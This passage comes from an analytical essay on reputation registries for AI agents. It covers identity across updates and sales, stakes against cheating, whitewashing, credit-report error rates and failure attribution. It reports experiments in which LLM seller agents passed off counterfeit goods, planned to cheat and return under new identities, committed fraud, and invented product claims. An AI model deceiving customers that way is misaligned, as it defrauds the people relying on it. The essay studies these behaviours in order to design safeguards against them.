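| Operator | The record carries on as if nothing had happened | One record, mixed with the operator's other agents | The record stays with the seller |

A record attached to the model is the least useful of the four, because a careless operator and a careful one could use the same model and a customer would see the same score for both. It might still help a customer form a first guess about an agent with little history.

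One argument against attaching records to running instances is that an operator could make many copies and keep only the lucky ones. Suppose each of a thousand copies gets 80% of its jobs right and does 30 jobs under its own number. By luck alone, about ten would have at least 29 successes, and the operator could send those ten to new customers and quietly retire the rest. Numbers are easy to get. Xiong and colleagues found that 446 transactions had registered 15,607 agents on Ethereum, nearly half of the total, with up to 182 in a single transaction. Most of these registrations were placeholders rather than working agents, but copies could be registered the same way.

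If the copies are identical, pooling their results is fair and quickly builds up a thin file. Together they would have done 30,000 jobs, enough to estimate the success rate to within half a percentage point. Lenders can't pool borrowers this way, because a person's payment history is little help in predicting how even a sibling will pay. The copies can come to behave differently, though, as each one builds up its own memory and takes in different documents. If an attacker took over one copy and it failed all 30 of its jobs, the pooled rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Each entry should therefore also name the instance, so that the operator can find the bad copy and a registry can suspend it without suspending the others.

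Attaching a record to a version works worst when an agent is sold, because the software can stay the same while its new owner has different motives. Attaching it to the operator handles a sale better, because the seller keeps their history and the buyer brings their own. But an operator's record would reveal little about a translation agent if the operator is known mostly for trading software, and it wouldn't show the overnight update at all. It seems best to label each entry with both the version and the operator. Customers could then check how the version has performed, how the operator has behaved, or how the version has performed under that operator, which is usually what matters.

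Some agents have the opposite problem, a fragmented file. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* is an undated proposal by a developer whose agent runs on three blockchains and so has three numbers and three separate reputations. Under TAP, the owner would use a digital signature to prove control of each number, instead of just listing the numbers in the registration file, and the agent would get a combined score. This is much safer than a credit bureau's matching, which relies on resemblance between records.

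TAP's main number also couldn't be transferred, to stop people from selling a reputation to a buyer who hadn't earned it. The developer accepts that this rules out honest sales too. The rule wouldn't stop every dishonest sale, since a seller could still hand over the private key or sell the company that holds it.

### When is an updated agent still the same agent?

Starting a new record after every change would be simple, but an operator who corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions would lose years of history, and operators might put off fixing real faults. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats an agent as its identity, memory and executable code, with a replaceable model and server. It distinguishes a move to new parts from a restart, a copy or a descendant, and sets rules for who may authorise a successor. This approach suits a personal assistant, whose user cares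 most about its memory and unfinished tasks. But the importer cares whether the next contract will be translated accurately, and an agent could keep all its memories and still translate worse.

Testing has to settle whether an agent is still the same after its model changes. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes an agent by its model, the outside material that defines it and the way people interact with it. Even with all of these fixed, an agent behaves a little differently each time it runs. The paper calls this replication variance, and counts a change of model as identity drift only if the new agent differs from the old one by more than that. To measure the difference, a tester would run the old agent several times on the same tasks, then the new one, and have an independent model judge the results. The judging should cover several dimensions,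 because a translation agent might keep its overall accuracy while getting worse at delivery dates.

The test needs to be large. If an update lowered accuracy from 90% to 85%, a tester who gave each version a separate batch of 100 contracts would miss the drop about four times in five. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 700 contracts per version, or fewer if both versions were given the same contracts. Such tests are practical for agents, which can translate hundreds of contracts in an afternoon, whereas no lender can retest a borrower after a divorce or a new job. Someone other than the operator should run the tests, and the operator should not see the contracts in advance.

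*Governable Individuals* (2026) defines continuity differently, for robots that go on learning after their release. It notes that with a registered identifier "the name outlives the substrate it named", and attaches identity to a fixed limit on what the robot may do. The robot can learn freely within the limit, subject to audit, but widening the limit requires a signature. For the importer, a signed limit would show, for instance, that the translation agent has not gained the power to make payments. It would not show how well the agent translates, so the importer would still need a performance test.

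Many operators rent their models, and the provider may change a model without their knowledge. A registry can retest agents at irregular intervals to catch these changes and any updates that operators chose not to declare.

### The cost of naming the operator

Attaching records to operators raises few problems for companies, whose names are usually public anyway. But if a public ledger linked a wallet to the name of someone who runs an agent from home, anyone could see what the agent had bought, from whom and when, and nobody could delete the entries. Companies could also reveal more than they want to. A competitor who learned which wallet belonged to the importer could find its ratings tagged "korean" and guess where it was looking for suppliers.

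The Social Security number came to be used both to look people up and to verify their identity, and the Federal Trade Commission pointed out that it could not be both widely known and secret. Worries about identity theft then led firms and courts to remove it from records, which made it harder to match records to people. Agents can avoid using one identifier for both purposes, because a public key identifies the holder and a separate private key proves control.

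A signed credential could also hide the operator's name. The operator would prove their identity once to an issuer, such as a bank, which would sign a statement that a certain key belongs to a verified person. The registry would show only a pseudonym, and the issuer would reveal the name if, say, a court ordered it. Loosemore similarly argues that a service should be able to check customers' permissions without learning more about them than it needs. *ERC-8226*, a draft standard for regulated assets on Ethereum, would have a verified person or company grant an agent authority limited in scope, time and money.

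This would protect people only in part. The pseudonym must stay the same from job to job for a record to build up, and a long list of purchases may be enough to identify someone. Using a different pseudonym in each registry would limit what an outsider could piece together. If several issuers served the same registry, they would have to prevent a person from collecting a pseudonym from each of them. The issuers would also hold a list of everyone's agents, which hackers and governments would both want. Some operators will refuse to take part, and their agents should still be able to do small jobs, with the customer's own limits as the main protection.

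### Which changes should a record survive?

| Change | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| Restart, new server, or another identical copy | It carries over |
| New number on another blockchain, with proof that the same owner controls both | It carries over, and the registry joins the two records |
| New model, instructions or tools, and an independent test finds no drift | It carries over |
| New model, instructions or tools, and nobody has tested the agent | The registry discounts it |
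| A test finds that behaviour has changed | It ends for the kinds of work affected, and a new one begins |
| New owner or operator | Good entries stop counting, but penalties remain |

A discount should reduce the amount of evidence without changing the success rate. Suppose the translation agent has completed 460 of 500 jobs successfully (92%) and then changes its model without a test. If the registry gives old jobs a tenth of their weight, the record counts as 46 successes in 50. The rate is still 92%, so an operator can't erase a bad record with a trivial update. But the plausible range widens from about 89–94% to about 81–97%, and new results count for more. If the agent gets only 15 of its next 20 jobs right, its rate drops to 87%, compared with 91% if the old jobs had kept their full weight. The one-tenth weight is arbitrary, and a registry could instead estimate the weight by checking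 how well agents' records before past updates predicted their results afterwards.

The rule for sales treats good and bad entries differently because, if a sale wiped out both, an operator could clear a disgraced agent's record by selling it to their own second wallet. TAP has a similar asymmetry, in that penalties stay on the main identity even if the owner disconnects the blockchain where they arose. Customers should still be able to read the old good entries, marked as the previous operator's. An honest buyer with a good record of their own would not have to start from nothing. Selling a company that operates agents should also count as a change of operator, though a registry might learn of the sale only from the news.

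Two requirements follow:

1. Every entry names the version that did the job and the operator responsible at the time, and the registry applies published rules when either changes. To test this, build up a good record for a trial agent, announce a new model without submitting it for testing, and then sell the agent. The registry passes if the evidence behind the score shrinks after the update, and if the buyer gets no credit for the old successes but does inherit any penalties.
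2. A relying party can confirm that an identifiable operator stands behind an agent, and can see that operator's penalties, without learning a private individual's name. To test this, give an outsider all the public data about a volunteer's agent. The system passes if the outsider cannot name the volunteer but the issuer of the credential can do so when it receives a valid legal claim.

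## When does the fear of losing a reputation keep an agent honest?

A good record brings an agent customers, so its operator has something to lose by cheating them. Whether that keeps the operator honest depends on how much one act of cheating would bring in and how long it would take to build another good record under a new name.

### What a good record is worth

Suppose an agent earns its operator $100 a month. Later income is worth less, partly because the business may not last, so suppose each month's income is worth 95% as much as the previous month's. The agent's future income is then worth 100 + 95 + 90.25 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or $2,000.

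The operator would lose all $2,000 only if cheating put them out of business for good. If they can whitewash by starting over with a new agent, they lose only the income they miss while the new agent has few customers. They lose about $530 if the new agent earns nothing for six months and then earns the old $100 a month, or $100 if it recovers after one month.

Now suppose a customer gives the agent $2,000 to buy supplies. An operator who could recover in six months would come out $1,470 ahead by keeping the money, so a stake of at least that much would remove the temptation. But the operator loses the stake and the reputation only if somebody discovers the theft. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

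*G < p × (L + S)*

where G is the gain from cheating, p the chance of discovery, L the income lost while a new identity recovers, and S the stake.

| Time a new identity needs to recover | Income lost (L) | Smallest stake that deters a $2,000 theft, if discovery is certain | The same, if discovery is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $100 | $1,900 | $3,900 |
| Six months | $530 | $1,470 | $3,470 |
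| Twelve months | $920 | $1,080 | $3,080 |
| It never recovers | $2,000 | None | $2,000 |

The same calculation applies when the gain from cheating is small. Suppose the translation agent could save a dollar per contract by using a worse model, and customers would catch one bad translation in 200. If the agent lost all its business until it recovered from being caught, each bad translation would cost it $2.65 on average if recovery took six months, but only 50 cents if it took one month. The agent would therefore make more money by working carefully only if recovery took six months.

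### Why a better reputation can also be a bigger temptation

Gatta and colleagues model this choice with a reputation that changes over time. The reputation has a level and a maturity, each between 0 and 1, and good work raises the level gradually. Level and maturity together determine how much business customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical version of the model, an agent with a level of 0.9 attracts 19% of the maximum volume if its maturity is 0.04, but 85% if its maturity is 0.81.

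In each period the agent either works honestly, and decides how much effort to make, or takes a share of the money in its hands and starts again. In slightly simplified notation, it stays honest when

*(f − a·k)·v − c + β·V(next) ≥ (θ − k)·v − R + β·V(new)*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| v | Volume of business, which grows with the level and maturity of the reputation | Up to 1 |
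| f | Fee per dollar of business | 0.06 |
| θ | Share of the business that the agent could steal | 0.70 |
| k | Stake per dollar of business | 0, then 0.10 |
| a | Cost of locking up a dollar of stake for one period | 0.03 |
| c | Cost of doing good work | Depends on effort |
| R | Cost of starting again | 0.05 |
| β | Value today of a dollar next period | 0.90 |

The left side is this period's fees, minus the cost of the stake and of good work, plus the discounted value of continuing with the current record. The right side is what the agent can steal, minus the stake it loses and the cost of starting again, plus the discounted value of a new identity.

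A better reputation increases both the future fees an agent can earn by staying honest and the money it can steal by cheating. If records change very slowly, effort can be left out of the comparison. Without a stake, staying honest is then worth 0.60v and cheating is worth about 0.70v − 0.045, where v is the agent's volume as a share of the maximum. Cheating therefore pays once the agent handles more than about 45% of the maximum volume, so small agents stay honest and successful ones cheat. These figures value a dollar next period at 90 cents. At 95 cents, staying honest is worth 1.20v and pays at every size. Gatta and colleagues note that future fees are discounted less when customers arrive more often, so an agent with steady work has more reason to stay honest than one that gets a few large jobs a year.

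A strong record is good evidence of an agent's past conduct, but removing the limits on such an agent also increases what it can gain by betraying its customers once. This complicates the common idea, which the paper on delegation shares, that agents with a strong record should work almost freely.

Gatta and colleagues also compare what can happen after the theft. Cheating is more attractive if much of the old record survives it. In a registry that simply averages ratings, an agent with 460 good jobs out of 500 drops only from 92% to 91.8% after stealing a deposit. A registry should therefore record thefts separately, so that good ratings can't dilute them.

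### What a stake costs an honest agent

In the same example, a stake of 10% of the business lowers the value of cheating to 0.60v minus 0.045, and cheating is no longer profitable at any size. The stake also lowers the value of honest work from 0.60v to 0.57v, because the operator can't use the locked money for anything else. Gatta and colleagues find that honest agents put less effort into their work as the stake rises, since each future customer brings in less profit. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. If locked money could earn more elsewhere than the agent's discount rate, a larger stake can increase a busy agent's temptation to cheat, although under their assumptions it never makes an honest agent cheat.

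Some proposals require much larger stakes. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of agents, divides the value at risk by the chance of detection and the share of the stake that a cheat forfeits, then recommends tripling the result for safety. For the $2,000 job above, with a 50% chance of detection and full forfeiture, the stake would be $12,000. If the operator could earn 10% a year on that money, staking it would cost $100 a month, which is everything the agent earns. *AgentCity* calculates a stake of $376,259 for one high-risk task and suggests that small operators pool their stakes. Pooling lowers the burden but weakens the deterrent, because a cheat in a pool of ten might lose only a tenth of the forfeited money.

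In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested stakes in a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over ten rounds, sellers could pass off cheap goods as good ones, which earned them $2 more per item than an honest sale. In some runs they could also attach an $8 stake to a listing, and a deceived buyer could claim it. By the formula above, the stake makes cheating on that listing unprofitable if buyers claim it more than a quarter of the time. Allowing stakes cut counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0, averaged over five runs. In a further test, the experimenters told sellers that a price war was under way, and counterfeit sales hardly differed, at 9.8 without stakes and 8.0 with them.

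When asked about their plans in the market without stakes, all the sellers intended to cheat near the end, and about 63% indicated that they intended to return under a new identity. But buyers in this market had so much money that every item sold, whatever the seller's rating. Sellers therefore lost no sales because of a bad reputation, and we can conclude little from the experiment about markets where they would.

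### Cheap names and the distrust of newcomers

Operators would have less reason to whitewash if customers treated new agents badly. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that there is good reason for this precaution. In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who cheat get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. In every round, some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive.

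The fear of losing a reputation keeps players honest when names are permanent, because other players can punish a cheater in the next round. Everyone then cooperates apart from occasional mistakes. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer. The players could deter this by all agreeing to stop cooperating after a single offence, but in a large group someone always cheats by mistake, which would end cooperation for everyone.

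When players can take new names for free, a group can sustain cooperation by letting veterans cheat newcomers about half the time (somewhat more if players leave quickly), as long as newcomers, including honest ones, put up with it. A half chance of losing 2 points lowers a newcomer's expected payoff by 1 point, which cancels the 1-point gain from cheating a veteran and returning under a new name. The veteran gains only 1 of the 2 points that the newcomer loses, so each arrival leaves the group about half a point poorer. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can do noticeably better in a large group where mistakes are rare but do happen. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95 if players stay for ten rounds on average, and to about 0.86 if they stay for four.

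The proof also implies that a discount is a better form of dues than restricting newcomers to small jobs, because the customer gains what the newcomer gives up. But in the model, cheating always gains an agent 1 point, while a real customer might trust a new agent with $5 or $5,000. A newcomer who offers a discount could still steal a large deposit, so agent markets probably also need to keep first jobs small.

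Agent markets also fit poorly with the assumptions that players can't choose their partners, that the public history is complete and true, and that nobody knows in advance when they will leave. An operator who plans to close next month has almost no future income to protect. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay in which sellers' negative feedback rose 44% before they left.

### Entry fees and one name per person

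An entry fee could replace the dues. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee wastes nothing if the players get the money back as a group, but that it shuts out poor players. In their example, wealthy players feel a fee only a hundredth as much as poor ones, so it takes a fee of at least 100 points to deter a wealthy player from cheating for a 1-point gain, but a poor player earns only about 10 points in a lifetime.

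Later work considers what reputation newcomers should start with. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) finds that giving them the highest reputation is best for the community as a whole but weakens its protection against whitewashing. For systems in which users' computers share resources directly, *Resource allocation in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2015) proposes lowering the starting reputation when whitewashing is common and raising it when it is rare. An agent registry could do the same instead of using one fixed starting range, as Hood's draft does.

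Friedman and Resnick proposed a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who someone is and certifies one pseudonym for them in each community. Encryption lets the intermediary sign the pseudonym without seeing it, much like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other players can then distrust anyone without a certificate, instead of distrusting every newcomer. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", where people would turn up in person to get one pseudonym each.

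For AI agents, the limit of one pseudonym would have to apply to each operator, since one operator may have good reasons to run many agents. All of an operator's agents would carry the same pseudonym. The limit would also have to cover the people behind a company, or they could get a new pseudonym by founding another company. The sealed envelope protects privacy better than a credential whose issuer can reveal the holder's name, but a defrauded customer can't find out whom to sue.

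### Why this is less of a problem with borrowers

Friedman and Resnick write that changing one's identity in real life often involves "national governments and cosmetic surgery". Even a borrower who escaped a bad credit file would still owe the money. The lender can sue or repossess a car bought with the loan, and a court can often order payment out of wages. Bankruptcy may cancel the debt, but only through a court, and it is recorded in the credit file.

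Lenders can recover some unpaid debt through the courts, so a borrower who defaults on $2,000 gains less than that, and the fear of a bad credit record only has to outweigh what the lender can't recover. Lenders also limit the sum at risk, for example with a credit card limit. If an agent's operator can't be traced, no one can sue the operator, so the agent's fear of losing its reputation has to outweigh the whole gain from cheating.

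### Does the loss fall on the agent or its operator?

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the "agent" is whoever decides to cheat. With an AI system, that might be the operator or the system itself, which might choose a dishonest method that nobody asked for. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law needs to reach both. Tracing each action to a person lets the law penalise careless or dishonest operators, but operators can't watch every decision. The paper compares punishing only operators to holding only Wal-Mart liable when an employee commits murder. It proposes companies that people own and AI systems run, and argues that an AI system would protect its company's money because it needs money and computing power to reach its goals.

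The fear of losing a reputation can keep an AI agent honest only if the agent changes its behaviour when it loses something. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with competing AI merchants that wrote their own product listings. The merchants ran on GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. When complaints lowered a merchant's rating and sales, the share of invented claims in its listings barely changed. The share fell when the merchant also received a short note after each drop in its rating, telling it to reconsider its behaviour. With a lasting memory of that lesson, the share fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect. When the penalty was explained in every round, the merchants talked about correcting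 themselves but still invented claims about half the time.

All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may work out without help why they lost a sale. On this evidence, though, the incentive mostly affects the operator, who sees the income fall and can add the note, change the model or switch the agent off. Even when the merchants didn't reform, the penalty protected buyers by reducing low-rated merchants' sales, so a reputation can filter out bad agents without deterring them.

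A reputation can't keep a seller honest if buyers ignore it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers running on GPT-5.1 got away with widespread fraud over repeated rounds because the AI buyers looked mostly at prices. The income these sellers lost by cheating, L in the formula, was therefore close to zero.

### How much should an agent be allowed to handle?

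The formula also gives an upper limit on the value an agent should control, since the gain from cheating must stay below p × (L + S). A newcomer has no reputation to lose, so only its stake counts toward its limit. According to Xiong and colleagues, the designers of ERC-8004 intended something similar, with customer feedback for small tasks and stakes or technical proofs for large ones. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes budget ceilings that depend on how well an agent does in audits. Neither approach ties the limit to what the operator would lose.

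The limit on how much money an agent may hold has to cover all its open jobs together. Otherwise, a thousand copies of the agent could cheat a thousand customers in the same minute, and the operator would lose the reputation and the stake only once. Credit bureaus address a similar problem by listing a borrower's other debts, so that a lender can see the total. ERC-8004 records feedback on an agent's work, but not how much of other people's money it is holding. A limit on the total would also cap the loss if a thief, who has no reputation to protect, took over the agent.

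A stake large enough to deter an agent from cheating may be far too small to compensate the victim. For example, a bad translation might save the agent a dollar but cause an importer to lose a shipment. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends relying first on the operator's liability and moving gradually towards insurance and stakes.

One requirement follows:

1. The total value that an agent could take from its open jobs stays below the chance of discovery multiplied by the sum of its stake and the income its operator would lose while a new identity recovers. Anything above that goes into escrow or needs a person's approval. To test this, offer a trial agent several jobs at once, each within the limit but together above it. Then ruin the agent's reputation, register a new one for the same operator, and measure how long it takes to earn as much as before. The system passes if it holds back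 the excess, and if the new agent takes at least as long to recover as the limit assumed.

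## How often are records wrong, and what do the errors do?

The fear of a bad record keeps an operator honest only if honest agents rarely get one. Call q the chance that an agent loses its reputation and stake by mistake. A cheating operator then loses p × (L + S) on average and an honest one loses q × (L + S), so cheating doesn't pay as long as

*G < (p − q) × (L + S)*

The operator in the earlier example needed a stake of $3,470, given a $2,000 theft, a six-month recovery and a one-in-two chance of discovery. A 10% chance of wrongful punishment raises that to $4,470. Researchers have measured how often credit reports are wrong, and much of their method would work for agents.

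### How the Federal Trade Commission counted errors

In 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study the accuracy of credit reports. The FTC published the main results in 2012 and a follow-up in 2015. Pilot studies had shown that people with low scores were less likely to volunteer and more likely to have serious errors, so inviting people purely at random would have made the reports look more accurate than they were. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) explains how the researchers dealt with this. The three bureaus supplied a random list of 174,680 people. The researchers sent extra invitations to those with below-average scores, offered them $75 instead of $25, and adjusted the invitations over ten mailings until the participants resembled the list in score, age, gender and region.

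Trained associates went through 2,968 reports by phone with 1,001 participants. An error counted as material if it concerned information that a FICO score uses, so a misspelt old address did not count. For each material error, the associate drafted a dispute letter, which the participant signed and posted to the bureau. FICO calculated what the score would be if the bureau accepted every change. After at least eight weeks, the associates obtained new copies of the reports, and if a bureau had made only some of the changes, FICO calculated another score.

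The researchers treated an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) point out in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* that some furnishers change any disputed entry, whatever their own books show, so this rule would count some accurate entries as errors. The count could also be too low, because participants probably missed some errors and a bureau may have refused some valid disputes.

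### Why the error rate can be 26% or less than 1%

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 262 people who disputed a possible material error | 1,001 participants |
| 21% ("one in five") | 206 people who got a change to at least one report | 1,001 participants |
| 13% | 129 people whose score changed | 1,001 participants |
| 5% | 52 people whose score rose into a better risk tier | 1,001 participants |
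| 20% | The same 52 people | The 262 who disputed |
| 2.2% | About 65 reports whose score rose into a better tier | 2,968 reports |
| 0.93% (industry-funded study) | About 36 reports whose score rose by 25 points or more | 3,876 reports |
| 0.51% (industry-funded study) | About 20 reports whose score rose into a better tier | 3,876 reports |

The drop from 26% to 5% comes mostly from errors too small to matter to a lender. Of the 129 people whose score changed, scores rose for 120 and fell for 9, and more than half saw changes of less than 20 points. But 27 people had at least one score rise by more than 50 points, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton.

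The 5% and the 2.2% describe the same errors, counted by person and by report. Someone with one bad report and two good ones counts as a person with an error in the 5%, but only one of their three reports counts as an error in the 2.2%. The better measure depends on what the lender reads. A lender that buys a single report may get the bad one, while a lender that averages three scores reduces the error's effect. Turner and colleagues note that 4.1% of participants had a score change of at least 30 points on one report, but only 1.6% had an average change that large.

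The "less than 1 percent" figure comes from Turner, Varghese and Walker (2011), *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports*, a study paid for by the bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA). CDIA's press release *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* (2013) summarised the study as showing that errors lowered scores less than 1% of the time. That figure counts only errors that lowered a score by at least 25 points or moved it to a worse risk tier. Scores rose by any amount after a dispute on 3.1% of reports. Many participants also found errors but never disputed them. If their disputes had gone like everyone else's, 1.9% of reports would have gained 25 points or more, almost the same as the FTC's 2%. Only 1.2% would have moved up a tier, still well below the FTC's 2.2%, though the two studies used different scoring models.

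The CDIA also announced that 95% of consumers are unaffected by errors. The FTC's 95% are the people who did not move up a risk tier, and they include many whose scores changed too little to move them. For a reputation system, the 5% who did move up seems the most useful of these figures, because a relying party would probably have treated those subjects differently.

Of the 262 people who filed a dispute, 56 got no change and 109 got only some of the changes they asked for. A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people with unchanged items. Of these, 37 now accepted the bureau's version, while 84 still believed at least one item was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up disputing it. Nobody checked who was right, so the number of remaining errors is unknown. If all 56 people who got no change were right, the share with a real error would be 26% rather than 21%. The disputes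 date from 2011, and the industry has since changed how it handles them, so today's rates may be different.

### Where the errors come from

The CDIA blamed 88% of errors on lenders and other suppliers of data, known as furnishers. But according to the FTC's 2015 report, the study's design could not show whether a furnisher or a bureau had caused an error. In over 80% of the disputes about debts in collection, and about 35% of those about credit accounts, people said the entry was not theirs at all. These disputes also leave the source of the error unclear, because a furnisher could have sent the wrong name, a thief could have opened the account, or the bureau could have put a correct entry in the wrong file.

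Some furnishers are clearly at fault. Mithal told the Senate about Asset Acceptance, which bought tens of millions of unpaid accounts for pennies on the dollar, some of them over ten years old. The FTC alleged that the company sent bureaus information it knew, or had reason to believe, was wrong, and the company agreed to a $2.5 million judgment. Each time a debt is sold, the entry moves further from the lender who knew what happened. Agents' ratings could become separated from their source in the same way if registries import them from each other without the original job files.

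A correct entry can also become wrong with time. The FTC accused HireRight, which checks job applicants' backgrounds, of reporting criminal records that courts had expunged, listing the same offence several times, and sometimes including another person's record. Some applicants lost job offers or other benefits as a result. An AI agent's record can become outdated overnight if the agent is updated.

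Unlike other errors, a software fault can affect a great many people at once. On 17 March 2022 Equifax put test code into the server that calculated its scores. Some models use the time since an event such as a late payment, and the faulty code measured it from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax fixed the code on 8 April. In an order against the company, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2025) reported that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, 139,000 of them by 25 points or more. Thousands may have been offered worse loans. Their credit files could have been accurate, so finding the fault required recalculating the scores, not just checking the files. In the same month another coding error duplicated disputed collection debts in 46,400 files, and Equifax took until at least November to remove the copies.

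The order also describes how Equifax handled disputes over bankruptcy records until February 2023. The company asked an outside vendor to search the public records again, accepted the automated answer, and did not meaningfully audit the vendor's data. A registry that buys test results from a monitoring company could easily make the same mistake.

### Large files have more errors, and thin files suffer more from them

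If ten furnishers each have an error in 1% of their records, a person with an account at all ten has a nearly 10% chance of at least one error. Turner and colleagues use this example to warn that longer files are more likely to contain an error, even if the error rate per record stays the same. An agent's file of 500 ratings with a 1% error rate would have a 99% chance of containing at least one error, but its average rating would hardly move. Agent registries should therefore measure the error rate per entry and, separately, how often errors change a customer's decision.

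One wrong entry matters much more in a thin file. An agent with four successes and one failure recorded by mistake shows a success rate of 80% when it should show 100%.

A thin file can mislead even when every entry is right. Suppose a customer accepts only agents with a success rate of at least 85%, and compare agents that really succeed 90% of the time with agents that succeed 75% of the time:

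| Jobs on record | Good agents (90%) that the customer rejects | Weak agents (75%) that the customer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 24% |
| 200 | About 1% | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

With ten jobs on record, luck determines the result in a quarter of cases in both groups. Statisticians call this imprecision noise, and Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) examines it in consumer credit. Good newcomers lose business because of it, and weak ones gain a reputation they haven't earned. Correcting entries can't remove noise, which shrinks only as more jobs are recorded.

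### Honest raters who get it wrong

Nobody at the importer reads Korean, so even its honest rating is partly a guess. Some failures also stay hidden at first. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that ordinary programs usually stop with an error message, while an agent can fail silently, with an early bad decision showing up only many steps later. A customer who posts a rating within a minute of delivery will miss such failures.

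Missed failures inflate agents' success rates and make good agents harder to tell from bad ones. Suppose one translation agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of contracts and another does so in 2%. If customers notice only a fifth of the mistakes, the records will show success rates of 98% and 99.6%. Telling the agents apart four times in five would then take over 700 jobs from each, compared with about 130 if customers noticed every mistake.

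The obvious remedy is to have an AI model read the job files and write the rating. The closest evidence on how well this works comes from a harder task, in which a model reads the log of a failed job by several agents and names the agent and the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a test for this called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each.

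*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) ran five commercial models on part of this test, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The models named the right agent 57–82% of the time and the right step 25–52% of the time. Every model was worse at finding the step in the set of longer logs, which averaged 29 steps, than in the set of shorter ones, which averaged 9. The set of longer logs was small, so each log counts for 3.6 percentage points. Stronger models have come out since.

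Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activity of small open models contained information missing from their answers. With the best of three prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in 14% of the shorter logs. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified the right step in 48%. A model's written verdict can therefore be less accurate than one based on its internal activity, but customers who rent a model through a web service can't access that activity.

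If a thousand customers all use the same model to write their ratings of a translation, they will repeat the same mistake, and averaging won't remove it. Averaging works better when customers misjudge the translation in different ways, because their errors partly cancel out. In this respect, ratings from a shared model are more like the faulty code at Equifax than a thousand separate opinions.

### Which agent in the chain was to blame?

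Suppose the translation agent hires a second agent to look up legal terms and a third to check the draft, and the contract still comes out wrong. Whoever writes the entry has to decide which of the three failed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the accuracy of that decision depends on the evidence, using 220 failures from three agent systems. The full record of each failure included every instruction and message that each agent received. With the full record, an automated investigator named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. When it saw only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

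Letting the investigator rerun the job from a suspicious step raised its accuracy in naming the right step to 33.3%, but its accuracy in naming the right agent only to 66.7%. These results also assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the task, which a customer like the importer usually doesn't. Without that answer, the investigator working from the full record named the right agent 59.1% of the time.

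Blaming the wrong agent narrows the gap between the records of good and bad agents. Suppose the agent that looks up terms ruins 10% of jobs and the other two never make a mistake, so 1,000 jobs produce 100 failures. If raters blame the right agent two times in three, the careless agent's recorded success rate will be about 93% and the faultless agents' about 98%, a gap of five points instead of ten. A faultless agent that always works with careless partners will look worse than one that chooses its partners well.

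In some cases there may be no single right answer about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code. The paper argues that models look poor at this task partly because the usual tests accept only one answer. When a model was asked several times, its answers matched the views of different experts. This is a fair defence of the models, but a registry that must put a failure on one agent's record still has to choose which agent.

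Which agent gets the blame can also depend on the rule used. Chen and colleagues blame the checker if it was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and didn't, while a customer might reasonably blame the agent that made the mistake. Registries could avoid part of this difficulty by holding the agent that accepted the job responsible for the whole result, as a customer does with a building contractor. That agent would then rate its own subcontractors, since it has the fullest logs, although it would have a motive to shift the blame to them.

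Specialised tools may help, but developers should be careful about how they test them. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program on labelled failures to compare the steps in a log and pick the one most likely to have caused the failure. It found the right step 90.86% of the time when researchers had planted the errors, but only 27.06% of the time on 218 natural failures. Planted errors may leave clearer traces, and the program also had far more of them to learn from. Either way, a vendor's report of 90% accuracy on planted errors does not show that its tool can assign blame in a real market.

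### Why most flagged agents may be honest

Suppose 1% of agents are bad. A registry has a warning flag that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly marks 5% of the honest ones, which would be a much better performance than any of the blame-finding results above on natural failures. Among 10,000 agents:

| | Bad | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
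| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

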